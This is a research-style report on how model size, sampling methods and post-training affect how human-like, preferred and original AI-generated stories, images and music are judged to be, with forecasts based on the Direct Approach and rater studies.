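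Adiwardana and colleagues measured how much the method of choosing replies matters. They first tested every version of Meena with the same procedure, which drew 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and kept the most probable. Switching to top-k sampling, with k at 40 and a temperature of 1, raised the best version's score from 72% to 74%. Adding a rule that removed repetitive replies raised it to 79%. Together, these changes closed half the gap to the human score without further training.

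The number of replies drawn mattered even more. Drawing 20 and keeping the most probable gave a score about 10 points higher than drawing one. But the chosen replies made sense less often with 400 draws than with 20, so choosing a more probable reply doesn't always help. Beam search, which looks directly for the most probable reply, gave repetitive answers. For "Why do you like the ocean?" it found several variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Ordinary sampling from a model of the same design produced a reply about moving to Hawaii to study marine biology, to which the model assigned a far lower probability.

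For images, the choice of sampler can change which training method looks best. One training method that Esser and colleagues tested had an average rank of 1.0 when the sampler took 50 steps to produce each picture, and 8.5 when it took five. In their preference study, changing the schedule of those steps while keeping the same trained model greatly affected which pictures people liked.

The best settings may also depend on scale. When Esser and colleagues cut the number of steps from 50 to five, an automatic score for how well pictures matched their captions fell by 4.3% for a small model but only 2.7% for the largest. Adiwardana and colleagues argued that a model needs low perplexity before it can write well at a high temperature. If that is right, a forecaster who tests every model at the same low temperature may underestimate how much scale helps. Tuning the settings separately for each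 model avoids this, but the trend then reflects tuning as well as scale.

### How long can a model pass for human?

Barnett and Besiroglu call their method for translating loss into human-likeness the Direct Approach. It starts with an ideal judge who knows exactly how probable every next token is, both for a human writer and for the model. The judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether the human or the model wrote it.

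The judge begins with even odds. A token that is twice as probable from the human as from the model doubles the odds that a human is writing, and a token that is half as probable halves them. If a human is writing, the natural logarithm of the odds rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human's:

D = L − E

This is the reducible loss, which for Chinchilla is about 0.25 nats per token with the original constants.

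If the judge stops at 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, the logarithm of the odds has to move by ln 9, or 2.20, in one direction or the other. The judge will be right nine times out of ten, so the average movement in the right direction is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. At 0.25 per token, this takes about seven tokens.

Real readers are slower. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person's log-odds move by only 1/s as much as the ideal judge's, where s is a constant they call the slowdown. A slowdown of 50 is equivalent to noticing 2% of the evidence. The expected length becomes

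K = s × 1.76 / (L − E)

With a slowdown (s) of 50, a person needs about 350 tokens of Chinchilla's writing, or roughly 300 words, to tell it from a human's. The table below repeats this calculation with both sets of scaling-law constants. Its last column estimates the training compute a model would need to pass for human over a 5,000-token story, assuming the same slowdown and the best split between parameters and data.

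| Constants | Ideal judge | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 50 | Compute for a 5,000-token story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 7 tokens | 70 tokens | 350 tokens | about 10^31 FLOP |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 11 tokens | 110 tokens | 550 tokens | about 10^29 FLOP |

Small changes in the inputs greatly change the compute required. Halving the reducible loss doubles the length over which a model's writing can pass for human, but with the original constants it takes about 100 times the compute. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) used this relationship to estimate the cost of training a model whose writing would pass for human over a 4,000-word scientific paper. With a slowdown of 10, the estimated cost was about 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would need something more than a scaled-up GPT.

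The slowdown matters just as much. Reducing it from 50 to 10, which assumes readers are better at spotting the model, multiplies the compute needed for the 5,000-token story by more than 30,000. Barnett and Besiroglu got their range for the slowdown by polling colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They proposed measuring the slowdown by revealing text one word at a time to volunteers, who would stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or the model had written it. Liu points out that nobody knows the exact probability of a human writing a given phrase, and suggests having volunteers tell two language models apart instead.

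Liu also made a rough estimate from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players saw perhaps 30 to 50 tokens from their partner and were right 60% to 70% of the time, which suggests they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu estimated that an ideal judge would gain 0.14 nats per token for GPT-4, one of the models in the game, so the slowdown would be between 5 and 14. With that slowdown, people would need only 35 to 100 tokens to tell Chinchilla's writing from a human's. But the game used several models, the players could ask questions, and Liu had to infer GPT-4's loss from an estimate of its compute, so the result is only slightly better than a poll.

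### Objections to the Direct Approach

The model that mostly writes noise shows a gap in the derivation. Loss determines how fast the judge gathers evidence from human text, but the rate for model text depends on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which researchers can't calculate from loss. Liu treats the two rates as equal, which is reasonable if the model is already very close to human. For the noise model they are very different, since its loss is barely higher than the good model's but the judge can identify it from one line of its output. The sampler also matters, because it changes what the judge reads without changing the loss.

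Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* questions the formula's assumptions that evidence builds up gradually and that the judge stops very near the chosen level of confidence. A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make an unmistakable error, such as showing a dead character alive in a later chapter. The length a judge needs would then depend mostly on how often such errors occur. Sempere also doubts that people resemble a slow ideal judge, because anyone who knew their own slowdown could correct for it. People probably misread some of the evidence, taking signs of a human as signs of a machine. Sempere still found the approach elegant and recommended publishing it as a conditional forecast of an upper limit on compute.

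E may also differ from the entropy of human text, because it comes from one fitted curve that depends on the models and data used. A model with a context of only a few thousand tokens can't use a clue from 200 pages earlier, so its loss would level off above the true entropy. The estimated reducible loss would then be too low, and a judge who remembered the clue would need less text than the formula predicts.

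Liu checked E against other estimates of the entropy of English by converting them all to bits per character. The original Chinchilla constant comes to about 0.54, while estimates from guessing games and file compression centre on roughly 0.8. The same conversion puts Chinchilla's total loss at only about 0.62, and no model's loss can be lower than the entropy of the text it is predicting. Either the estimates describe different kinds of text or the conversion is off, so the gap is only weak evidence that E is too low. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the constants may not apply beyond the original models and data. Their method would work with a better value of E, although the forecasts could change by orders of magnitude.

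A model can also be good without being hard to detect, as in Barnett and Besiroglu's example of Go, so they present their result as an upper limit. Readers might recognise a model's stories at once by their tidy endings and still prefer them to most human stories. The limit is weak evidence of when readers will have that preference, and it could be many orders of magnitude too high. Epoch AI later used the same framework to forecast AI's arrival, and its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes a warning that the results aren't the authors' overall view.

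Typical text isn't good text, which is a more serious problem for creative work. The Direct Approach allows researchers to fit a separate scaling law to fiction, or even to prize-winning fiction, but there isn't much prize-winning fiction to use.

Lower prediction error can improve what a model is able to write, even if its average output remains ordinary. A model that predicts text well has to adjust to the quality of what it has read so far, because a skilful opening makes a skilful next sentence more probable. A perfect predictor given the first page of a Chekhov story would continue it as Chekhov might have. But the prompt or later training has to bring out the better writing.

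A forecaster also can't identify good writing by how surprising it is. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared raters' judgements of individual expressions with the expressions' perplexity. About a quarter of the expressions that raters considered creative had below-average perplexity, and 8% were in the most predictable quarter. In text from OLMo, a family of open models, more surprising expressions were less likely to make sense in context, but the researchers saw no such effect in human writing.

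For current chatbots, the most important objection is that post-training replaces the objective. A company that trains a model on people's preferences wants it to write replies they like, even if it becomes worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Its loss on those pages is then of little use for judging its replies. Post-training on preferences raised the score of Esser and colleagues' largest image model on a test of following prompts from 0.68 to 0.71, compared with a rise from 0.64 to 0.68 from the previous increase in model size.

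*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that loss can be a poor predictor of how good a model will be after post-training. The paper studied problems with checkable answers and best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the best. Best-of-N can succeed only if the model is likely enough to produce a good response in N tries, a property the paper calls coverage. In an experiment on finding routes through graphs, the KL divergence, a measure of prediction error, kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

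Two invented models, Ash and Birch, both have a loss about 0.5 nats per text above the minimum, but their output differs. Ash writes nonsense 39% of the time and otherwise writes exactly as people do, so it produces each human text about 1.65 times less often than people do. Birch never writes nonsense, but it produces the most unusual 5% of human texts about 60,000 times less often than people do. A reader would prefer Birch at first. With ten attempts and a good editor, though, Ash can produce anything a person might write, while Birch will almost never produce the unusual 5%. If the best stories are in that 5%, Ash is the better starting point for post-training.

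Chen and colleagues define coverage by how many human responses a model produces at least N times too rarely. Researchers usually can't measure this directly because they don't know how likely people were to give each response. Chen and colleagues instead proposed a tournament between saved versions of a model. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked better versions for best-of-N than choosing by lowest KL divergence did.

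## What do raters say when they compare small and large models?

The most direct way to learn how scale affects quality for readers is to train one kind of model at several sizes, give each the same prompts, and ask people to rate the output. Few teams have done this because it means paying for several training runs and for hundreds of people to read the results. Most of the text experiments date from 2020 to 2022. Their models are obsolete, but the experiments still show how ratings changed with size when little else changed.

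### Can readers tell that a machine wrote it?

In 2020 OpenAI tested how well people could spot news articles by GPT-3, which it had trained in eight sizes. For each size, about 80 Americans took a quiz built from 25 real headlines and subtitles. Under each headline they saw either the original article or a model-written one of about 200 words, and rated how likely it was that a human had written it. The table shows how often they were right, excluding "I don't know" answers. Guessing would give 50%.

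| Parameters | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

Another group, who read articles by a deliberately bad model, were right 86% of the time, so participants were mostly paying attention. People spent longer on the larger models' articles but judged them less accurately. When OpenAI tried articles of about 500 words, accuracy for the largest model was again 52%.

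The decline is uneven, but the margin above 50% roughly follows a power law. In a fit to the seven smaller models, the margin shrinks by about 46% with each tenfold increase in parameters. This predicts 53% for the 175-billion-parameter model, very close to the measured 52%. The forecast was easy, though, because the 13-billion-parameter model was already at 55% and the score can't fall far below 50% unless the model's articles seem more human than the real ones.

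*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test that included fiction. It compared the largest GPT-3 with the largest GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Both models received the same three sample texts before writing and used a temperature of 0.7. Each of 780 crowd workers read five passages of at least 100 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one.

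| Type of text | Correct answers, GPT-2 | Correct answers, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 58% | 50% |

Raters' ability to tell model text from human text dropped from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and it dropped most for stories, the only creative category. The human stories came from Reddit comments not filtered for quality, so GPT-3's stories only had to resemble amateur writing. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also had different training data, so we can't attribute the whole drop to parameter count.

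The readers also used poor methods. In a sample of reader explanations, Clark and colleagues found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and tone, as about content. Readers sometimes cited the same feature as evidence of human writing and of machine writing. Three practice examples with explanations raised accuracy on GPT-3's stories by about nine percentage points, although the gain wasn't statistically significant for stories alone. Readers can therefore score near 50% because they are poor at telling the texts apart, even when the model hasn't reached human quality.

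By 2026 small models could pass this kind of test. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of short news texts from 1,054 people, who used a slider to show how sure they were that a human or a machine had written each one. The six models ranged from Gemma and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters each, to GPT-4o. Each model's average score fell between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 means undecided, and the differences between models weren't statistically significant.

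About 98% of the texts were machine-made, so only around 50 judgements can have been of human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The comparison between models, which is the part that matters for scale, has much more data. In 2020, people could identify articles from a 6.7-billion-parameter model 60% of the time. The designs differ, but better training data and post-training have probably since made the output of 7-billion-parameter models as hard to identify as GPT-3's was only at a much larger size. For short news items, this test can now show almost no further progress, and it doesn't measure whether people like the text.

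### Forecasting a 52-billion-parameter model

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked people which model they preferred, comparing five that ranged from 197 million to 52 billion parameters. They had trained each model on 400 billion tokens, using between 4.7 × 10^20 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP of compute. To make each base model behave like an assistant, they gave it a 4,600-word prompt with 14 sample conversations.

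Contractors asked for help with any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw replies from two models and chose the more helpful and honest one. The team randomised the order of the replies and slowed the faster model down so that contractors couldn't identify it by its speed. Across about 6,000 comparisons, Elo scores rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of parameter count up to 13 billion, but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion.

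Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the published win rates among the four smaller models, with each pair counted equally, gives ratings of 0, 110, 171 and 298. The best-fitting straight line through these ratings rises by 160 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, which would put the 52-billion-parameter model at 390. Its actual results against the other four put it at about 305, which is 85 points below the forecast.

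| Opponent of the 52-billion model | Forecast win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 197 million | 90% | 84% |
| 810 million | 83% | 75% |
| 2.7 billion | 78% | 66% |
| 13 billion | 63% | 55% |

Chance is unlikely to fully explain the misses, since all four forecasts were off in the same direction, by 6 to 12 percentage points. The team tested 14 pairings, including some with different prompts, so a typical pairing had a little over 400 comparisons and a standard error of about 2.4 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because three to five comparisons usually came from the same conversation.

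Askell and colleagues didn't believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the contractors, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had simple instructions and a financial reason to finish quickly. Random clicking alone can't explain why only the last step up in size showed no improvement, because it would shrink the differences between smaller models by about as much. The explanation works only if contractors could see what was wrong with a small model's replies but missed the subtler advantages of a large one.

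*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. The workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. A model trained to predict the workers' choices was right on 74% of pairs of replies from the earliest assistant but only 67% of pairs from the best assistants, which suggests that good replies are harder to rank than bad ones.

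The same study also suggests that workers could recognise replies better than the 13-billion model's. They clearly preferred a 52-billion model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to one that had only learned to imitate the effect of the long prompt. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict raters' choices, and the language model then trains to score well with it. Workers even preferred the best RLHF model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into that. The team had picked some of these workers for the quality of their own writing, so the group may have been better judges than the 2021 group. RLHF may also create differences that are easier to see than those from size.

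A shortage of training data could also have caused a real slowdown. Every model was trained on the same 400 billion tokens, about 2,000 per parameter for the smallest model and fewer than eight for the largest, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Under the original Chinchilla formula, with the data fixed, going from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters lowers loss by 0.10 nats per token, and going from 13 to 52 billion lowers it by 0.06.

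Fitting the four smaller models' ratings to that predicted loss, instead of to the logarithm of parameters, gives a forecast of 299 for the largest model, close to its measured rating of 305. The close match is partly luck, because the same line misses the 13-billion-parameter model by 33 points and the formula comes from other models and data. Still, the flattening can be explained without careless raters or a limit to what scale can do. The models may have improved less at that step, which a forecast based on parameters alone couldn't have anticipated.

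Having careful readers judge the same outputs again would help show whether the contractors missed a real difference between the models. If the readers preferred the 52-billion-parameter model 63% of the time, that would suggest the contractors did miss one, while a result near 55% would suggest the models really were close.

The rating gap between small and large models can also change with how the models pick words and what raters are used to. When Bai and colleagues compared Anthropic's models again in 2022, the Elo gaps between sizes were smaller than in 2021. They attributed this mainly to dropping top-p sampling, which had limited the models to the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. They also suspected that raters' expectations had changed after months of talking to better models.

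### A gentler slope for answers to questions

OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, answered questions by searching the web and writing a few paragraphs with references. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on human demonstrations. To measure the effect of size, they used a reward model instead of human raters, whose judgements were expensive and noisy. The reward model's scores had predicted human preferences well in a separate check.

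Doubling the number of parameters raised the score by roughly 0.09, although the trend was noisy. A one-point difference in score corresponds to a 73% win rate, or 174 Elo points. A tenfold increase in parameters is 3.32 doublings, so it adds 0.30 to the score, which corresponds to 52 Elo points, or a 57% win rate. Doubling the number of demonstrations added 0.13, so for this task adding demonstrations helped more than increasing model size by the same proportion.

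Choosing among several answers helped more than either. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter model, human raters preferred it to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. That is a gain of 131 Elo points. At 52 points per tenfold increase in parameters, achieving the same gain through scale would take over 300 times as many parameters.

### Pictures and music

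Google's Parti, a picture generator from 2022, is a useful comparison with text because it converts a picture into a sequence of tokens and learns to predict them one at a time, with the same kind of loss as a language model. Google trained four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, on the same data. Training loss and an automatic measure of picture quality both improved with each increase in size.

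Raters compared images from the 3-billion-parameter and 20-billion-parameter models for about 1,600 prompts, with a majority of five raters deciding each comparison. The larger model won on realism for 56.8% of prompts and on matching the prompt for 62.7%. These figures may overstate individual raters' preferences, because majority voting exaggerates a small lead. If each rater independently favoured the larger model 57% of the time, that model would win about 63% of majority decisions.

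The larger model's advantage in matching the prompt was greatest for pictures that had to include writing, show an unusual viewpoint or depict something imaginary. The two models matched the prompt equally well for fruit, vegetables and other plants. When asked for a blue Porsche 356 in front of a yellow brick wall, the 20-billion-parameter model drew the correct car, while the 3-billion-parameter model drew a clean, believable sports car that doesn't exist.

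Scale thus seems to have helped more with the part of the task that has something like a right answer, such as whether the car is a Porsche 356, than with realism, where two pictures can both look real in different ways. If fiction is similar, larger models should improve fastest at things like keeping the facts of a plot straight, and more slowly at whatever makes one competent story more enjoyable than another. Nobody has established this, but it seems a reasonable starting assumption.

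Music gives a less tidy result. Meta trained its music generator MusicGen in three sizes, and listeners rated 30-second clips from 1 to 100.

| Parameters | Perplexity | Overall quality | Match to description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 56.1 | 78.3 ± 1.4 | 82.5 ± 1.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.4 | 81.9 ± 1.4 | 82.9 ± 1.5 |
| 3.3 billion | 46.1 | 79.2 ± 1.3 | 83.5 ± 1.3 |

Perplexity kept falling as the models grew, but listeners rated the middle size highest for quality. Ratings for how well the clips matched their descriptions rose with each increase in size, but by less than the margin of error. On a different set of descriptions, Meta's listeners gave the largest model 84.8 for quality and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 80.7, while the 1.5-billion model scored higher for matching the description. The apparent peak at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore more likely to reflect the choice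 of clips and listeners than a real limit.

A later and larger study, *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025), supports that reading. More than 2,500 people made 15,600 comparisons between ten-second clips, choosing the clip they preferred in half of them and the one that better fitted a description in the other half. MusicGen's small and medium versions tied on preference, and the large version was far enough ahead of both to win about 58% of the time. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) also found that MusicGen's win rates correlated with its size.

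Raters don't always prefer the larger model, even within the same family. In a study by Grötschla and colleagues, listeners rated the large version of the audio generator AudioLDM 2 well below the version made specifically for music. Suitable training apparently affected their ratings more than size did.

### What a tenfold increase in parameters was worth

These experiments used different raters, questions and methods, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. Converting them all to Elo points per tenfold increase in parameters still gives a sense of the range.

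| Comparison | Elo per tenfold increase | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistants, 197 million to 13 billion | 160 | 72% |
| Anthropic's assistants, 13 to 52 billion (direct comparison) | 58 | 58% |
| WebGPT (judged by a reward model) | 52 | 57% |
| Parti, matching the prompt (majority votes) | 110 | 65% |
| Parti, realism (majority votes) | 58 | 58% |
| MusicGen, 300 million to 3.3 billion | 55 | 58% |

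Four of the six values fall between 50 and 60, but each has a wide margin of error, so the agreement is probably partly a coincidence. A forecaster with no other information might guess that a model with ten times the parameters will win between 55% and 65% of comparisons if the training recipe stays the same. The much steeper trend in the first row comes from models small enough to make obvious mistakes, so it would be a poor guide to current ones. None of the experiments covers more than about a hundredfold increase in size, so the table can't show how long these trends will last.

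Researchers can also compare models without asking people what they like, by measuring how far a political message changes readers' opinions. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) found that persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. The leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. A larger study of conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), estimated that each tenfold increase in scale moved opinions by a further 1.59 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.13. The researchers gave some of the models identical post-training, so differences in post-training couldn't be mistaken for the effect of scale in that group.

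### When post-training outweighs size

The clearest case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used model trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on example responses written by 40 contractors, then trained them further with RLHF, using the contractors' rankings of model outputs.

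Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, a lead of about 300 Elo points. Anthropic's largest assistant led its smallest by roughly the same amount on Anthropic's own Elo scale. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT still won 71% of the time, a lead of about 156 points.

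These results are relevant to creative work because 46% of customers' requests were for generating text and another 11% were for brainstorming. A typical example in the paper asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. But part of InstructGPT's lead probably came from doing what the user asked. A base model may continue that request with a list of other story ideas, and a rater will then prefer almost any story about the bear. The 71% figure is a better estimate of how much post-training improved the responses themselves, because the examples in the prompt showed GPT-3 what to do.

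InstructGPT may also have learned the tastes of the small team that supplied its training data. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a second group of contractors who had supplied none, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both groups were paid contractors following OpenAI's instructions, so the result may not hold for people who read fiction for pleasure.

A better prompt can matter as much as a larger model. Askell and colleagues' contractors preferred the 13-billion-parameter model when given its full 4,600-word prompt over the same model given a single sample conversation 56% of the time. They preferred the 52-billion-parameter model over the 13-billion-parameter one 55% of the time.

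Post-training can also matter as much as size in music and persuasion. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) describes a music generator with 400 million parameters that was post-trained on preferences. In a test of 100 pairs of clips, each judged five times, its wins over the original model exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12. Leaving ties aside, that is a win rate of about 62%, higher than the rate at which MusicGen's largest version beat its smallest. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), notes that suitable post-training has allowed a small open model to match or beat a much larger leading one at changing people's minds.

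Size still matters. A company can apply the same post-training to a larger base model, and the two improvements may well add up. But post-training changes between generations, by amounts that no curve based on parameters or training compute can predict. A forecast of how much better next year's model will be than this year's at writing stories therefore has to include a guess about its post-training.

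### Newer models and the same stories

Few studies seem to have had people compare fiction from several sizes of one recent model family. The closest recent evidence concerns reasoning models, which are trained with heavy reinforcement learning and write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven readers compare 60 pairs of stories, each with one by a reasoning model and one by an ordinary model from the same company. The readers chose the story they preferred overall and also judged qualities such as empathy.

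Readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's 60% of the time when GPT-5's reasoning effort was set to automatic and 63% when it was set to high. They favoured GPT-5 most strongly for provoking emotion (71%) and for empathy (69%). Readers chose stories by DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, over those by DeepSeek's V3 only 43% of the time, although the interval of 34% to 51% just includes an even split.

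The DeepSeek comparison is the more informative of the two, because OpenAI may have changed almost anything between GPT-4o and GPT-5. DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3's base model further training, mostly on problems with checkable answers, so the two have the same number of parameters. That training greatly improved the model's maths, but readers didn't like its stories any better. A longer version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that R1's stories were 95 words longer on average, but that length didn't predict which DeepSeek story readers would choose. One pair of models can't show that such training never helps with fiction, but the result means a forecaster can't assume that compute used for reasoning will raise story ratings the way it raises maths scores.

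The readers also differed from one another more than the models did. One chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another only 37%, while the average was 55%. With only seven readers, replacing one or two could move the average by several points, which is as large as the difference some of the experiments above found between models of very different sizes.

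## Does scale make output more original?

Preference ratings don't show whether scale makes stories more original, because a reader who prefers a larger model's story may like its clearer sentences, its less familiar plot or both. Researchers therefore have to separate originality from polish. A polished story is coherent and grammatical and follows the prompt. Originality covers novelty (how much a story differs from existing ones), surprise (how far it departs from what a reader would expect at each point) and variety (how much the model's stories differ when it gets the same request repeatedly).

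| Quality | Typical measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | Scores from raters or an automatic judge | Raters may reward length or familiarity |
| Novelty | Distance from a collection of existing texts | Nonsense is also far from existing texts |
| Surprise | How improbable each token is, given the text so far | A plot twist in ordinary words can score low, and a typo scores high |
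| Variety | Number of different answers to one request | The answers may all be bad |

Measures of novelty often rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or passage, so that similar meanings have similar numbers. In the Divergent Association Task, for example, the test-taker lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible, and the score is the average distance between their embeddings. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) notes that random sampling can distort this test, since words picked at random tend to be unrelated. It proposes a test that counts novelty only when the words are also appropriate. On that test, smaller models tended to be more novel but less appropriate than larger ones.

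### Asking the same question ten times

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured variety by sending each of 1,100 requests to a model ten times. They used requests that different people would answer differently, such as "Tell me a riddle". They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so changing the characters' names wasn't enough. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs applied this rule, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of another 100 pairs.

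The team also calculated a score that combines variety with quality. The score is based on a user who, after each answer, has an 80% chance of asking for another, so later answers count for less. The first answer carries 22% of the weight, the second 18% and the third 14%. Repeated answers count for nothing. A model that gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 8 out of 10, therefore scores 1.8, while a model that gives ten different answers, each with a quality of 5, scores 5.

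| Model | Different answers out of ten | Combined score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

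Larger models mostly gave fewer distinct answers. The smallest Llama gave the most, but it had the lowest combined score because many of its answers were poor. The Llama models come from three releases that may have had different post-training, which could explain why the 70-billion-parameter model varied less than the 405-billion one. Within the 3.1 release, variety still fell from 5.24 at 8 billion parameters to 3.20 at 405 billion. However, GPT-4o gave slightly more distinct answers than GPT-4o mini.

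The models can produce more varied answers than they give by default. Zhang and seven colleagues wrote their own answers to 100 of the requests. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the eight people's variety when the team kept asking for a different answer and left the earlier ones in the conversation. Telling the models to be unique helped much less. Repeated asking helps someone who wants ten riddles, but people who each ask for only one may still get the same riddle.

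### How predictable is the next sentence?

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) is the largest study of surprise in fiction. Sui gave 28 models the beginnings of stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Each model wrote the next sentence in the same number of tokens as the human author's, then scored both sentences by its loss per token. Sui divided the human sentence's score by the model sentence's score, so a ratio above 1 means the human sentence was more surprising to the model.

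For the 7-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 and the *New Yorker* stories, the scores were roughly 2.4 nats per token for the human author's words and 1.1 for the model's own, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 9% and 33%. The table shows the median ratios for the three model families that Sui tested at several sizes. Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

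| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Added by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.18 | 3.02 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.33 | 1.13 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 2.16 | 3.00 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.92 | 1.71 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 2.34 | 3.61 | 1.27 |

The base models' ratios hardly changed with size, though Gemma's rose slightly. Instruction tuning increased the ratio in every family, but by less in the largest model than in the smallest. The decline wasn't always steady, as the tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma had a ratio of 3.27, lower than both the smaller and larger versions.

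These ratios greatly exaggerate the difference between the texts, because a model assigns high probability to its own writing. When Sui had Llama 3.1 8B score sentences by four other tuned models, the ratios fell to between 1.02 and 1.16. Two of the four were Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Their sentences were equally predictable to Llama, at 2.74 nats per token on the *New Yorker* stories, compared with 3.11 for the human authors. This supports the finding that size matters little, but it is a single comparison between models that differ only threefold in size.

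Sui puts more weight on another measure, pointwise mutual information, which is how much more probable a sentence becomes given the story so far. The models' sentences depended more on the preceding story than the human writers' did, and this gap remained when Llama did the scoring. On the *New Yorker* stories, the gap was 6% to 13% smaller for each family's largest base model than for its smallest. So scale may help a little on the more reliable measure, though the largest models had four to seven times as many parameters as the smallest.

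Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared base models' uncertainty while writing up to 1,024 tokens with the models' loss on human text. The two values would be equal for an ideal predictor, but the models became more uncertain as they wrote, and their text got worse. Length alone probably doesn't explain why Sui found the opposite gap in single sentences, because the two values should be close at the start of a text. The studies also used different stories, and Cao and colleagues took theirs from Reddit.

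Both studies found that the gap for base models changes only slowly with size. Cao and colleagues calculated that, at a scaling exponent of −0.10, close to what they measured for text, reducing the gap tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data. They also found that instruction tuning lowers uncertainty, but it left the largest models they tested too certain. That is hard to reconcile with Sui's finding that tuning does less harm to larger models.

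### Better stories, similar novelty

*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured polish and novelty in the same stories. Three copies of a model each wrote a science-fiction story of about 300 words, commented on the others' drafts and revised their own without seeing the others' revisions. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including logic and character depth. The team measured novelty by comparing the stories' word frequencies and embeddings with those of 1,003 classic science-fiction novels.

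| Writer | Average judge score | Novelty of wording | Novelty of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3.73 | 2.63 | 0.449 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.00 | 2.64 | 0.441 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 3.37 | 2.41 | 0.329 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 3.78 | 2.25 | 0.386 |
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 2.57 | 0.388 |

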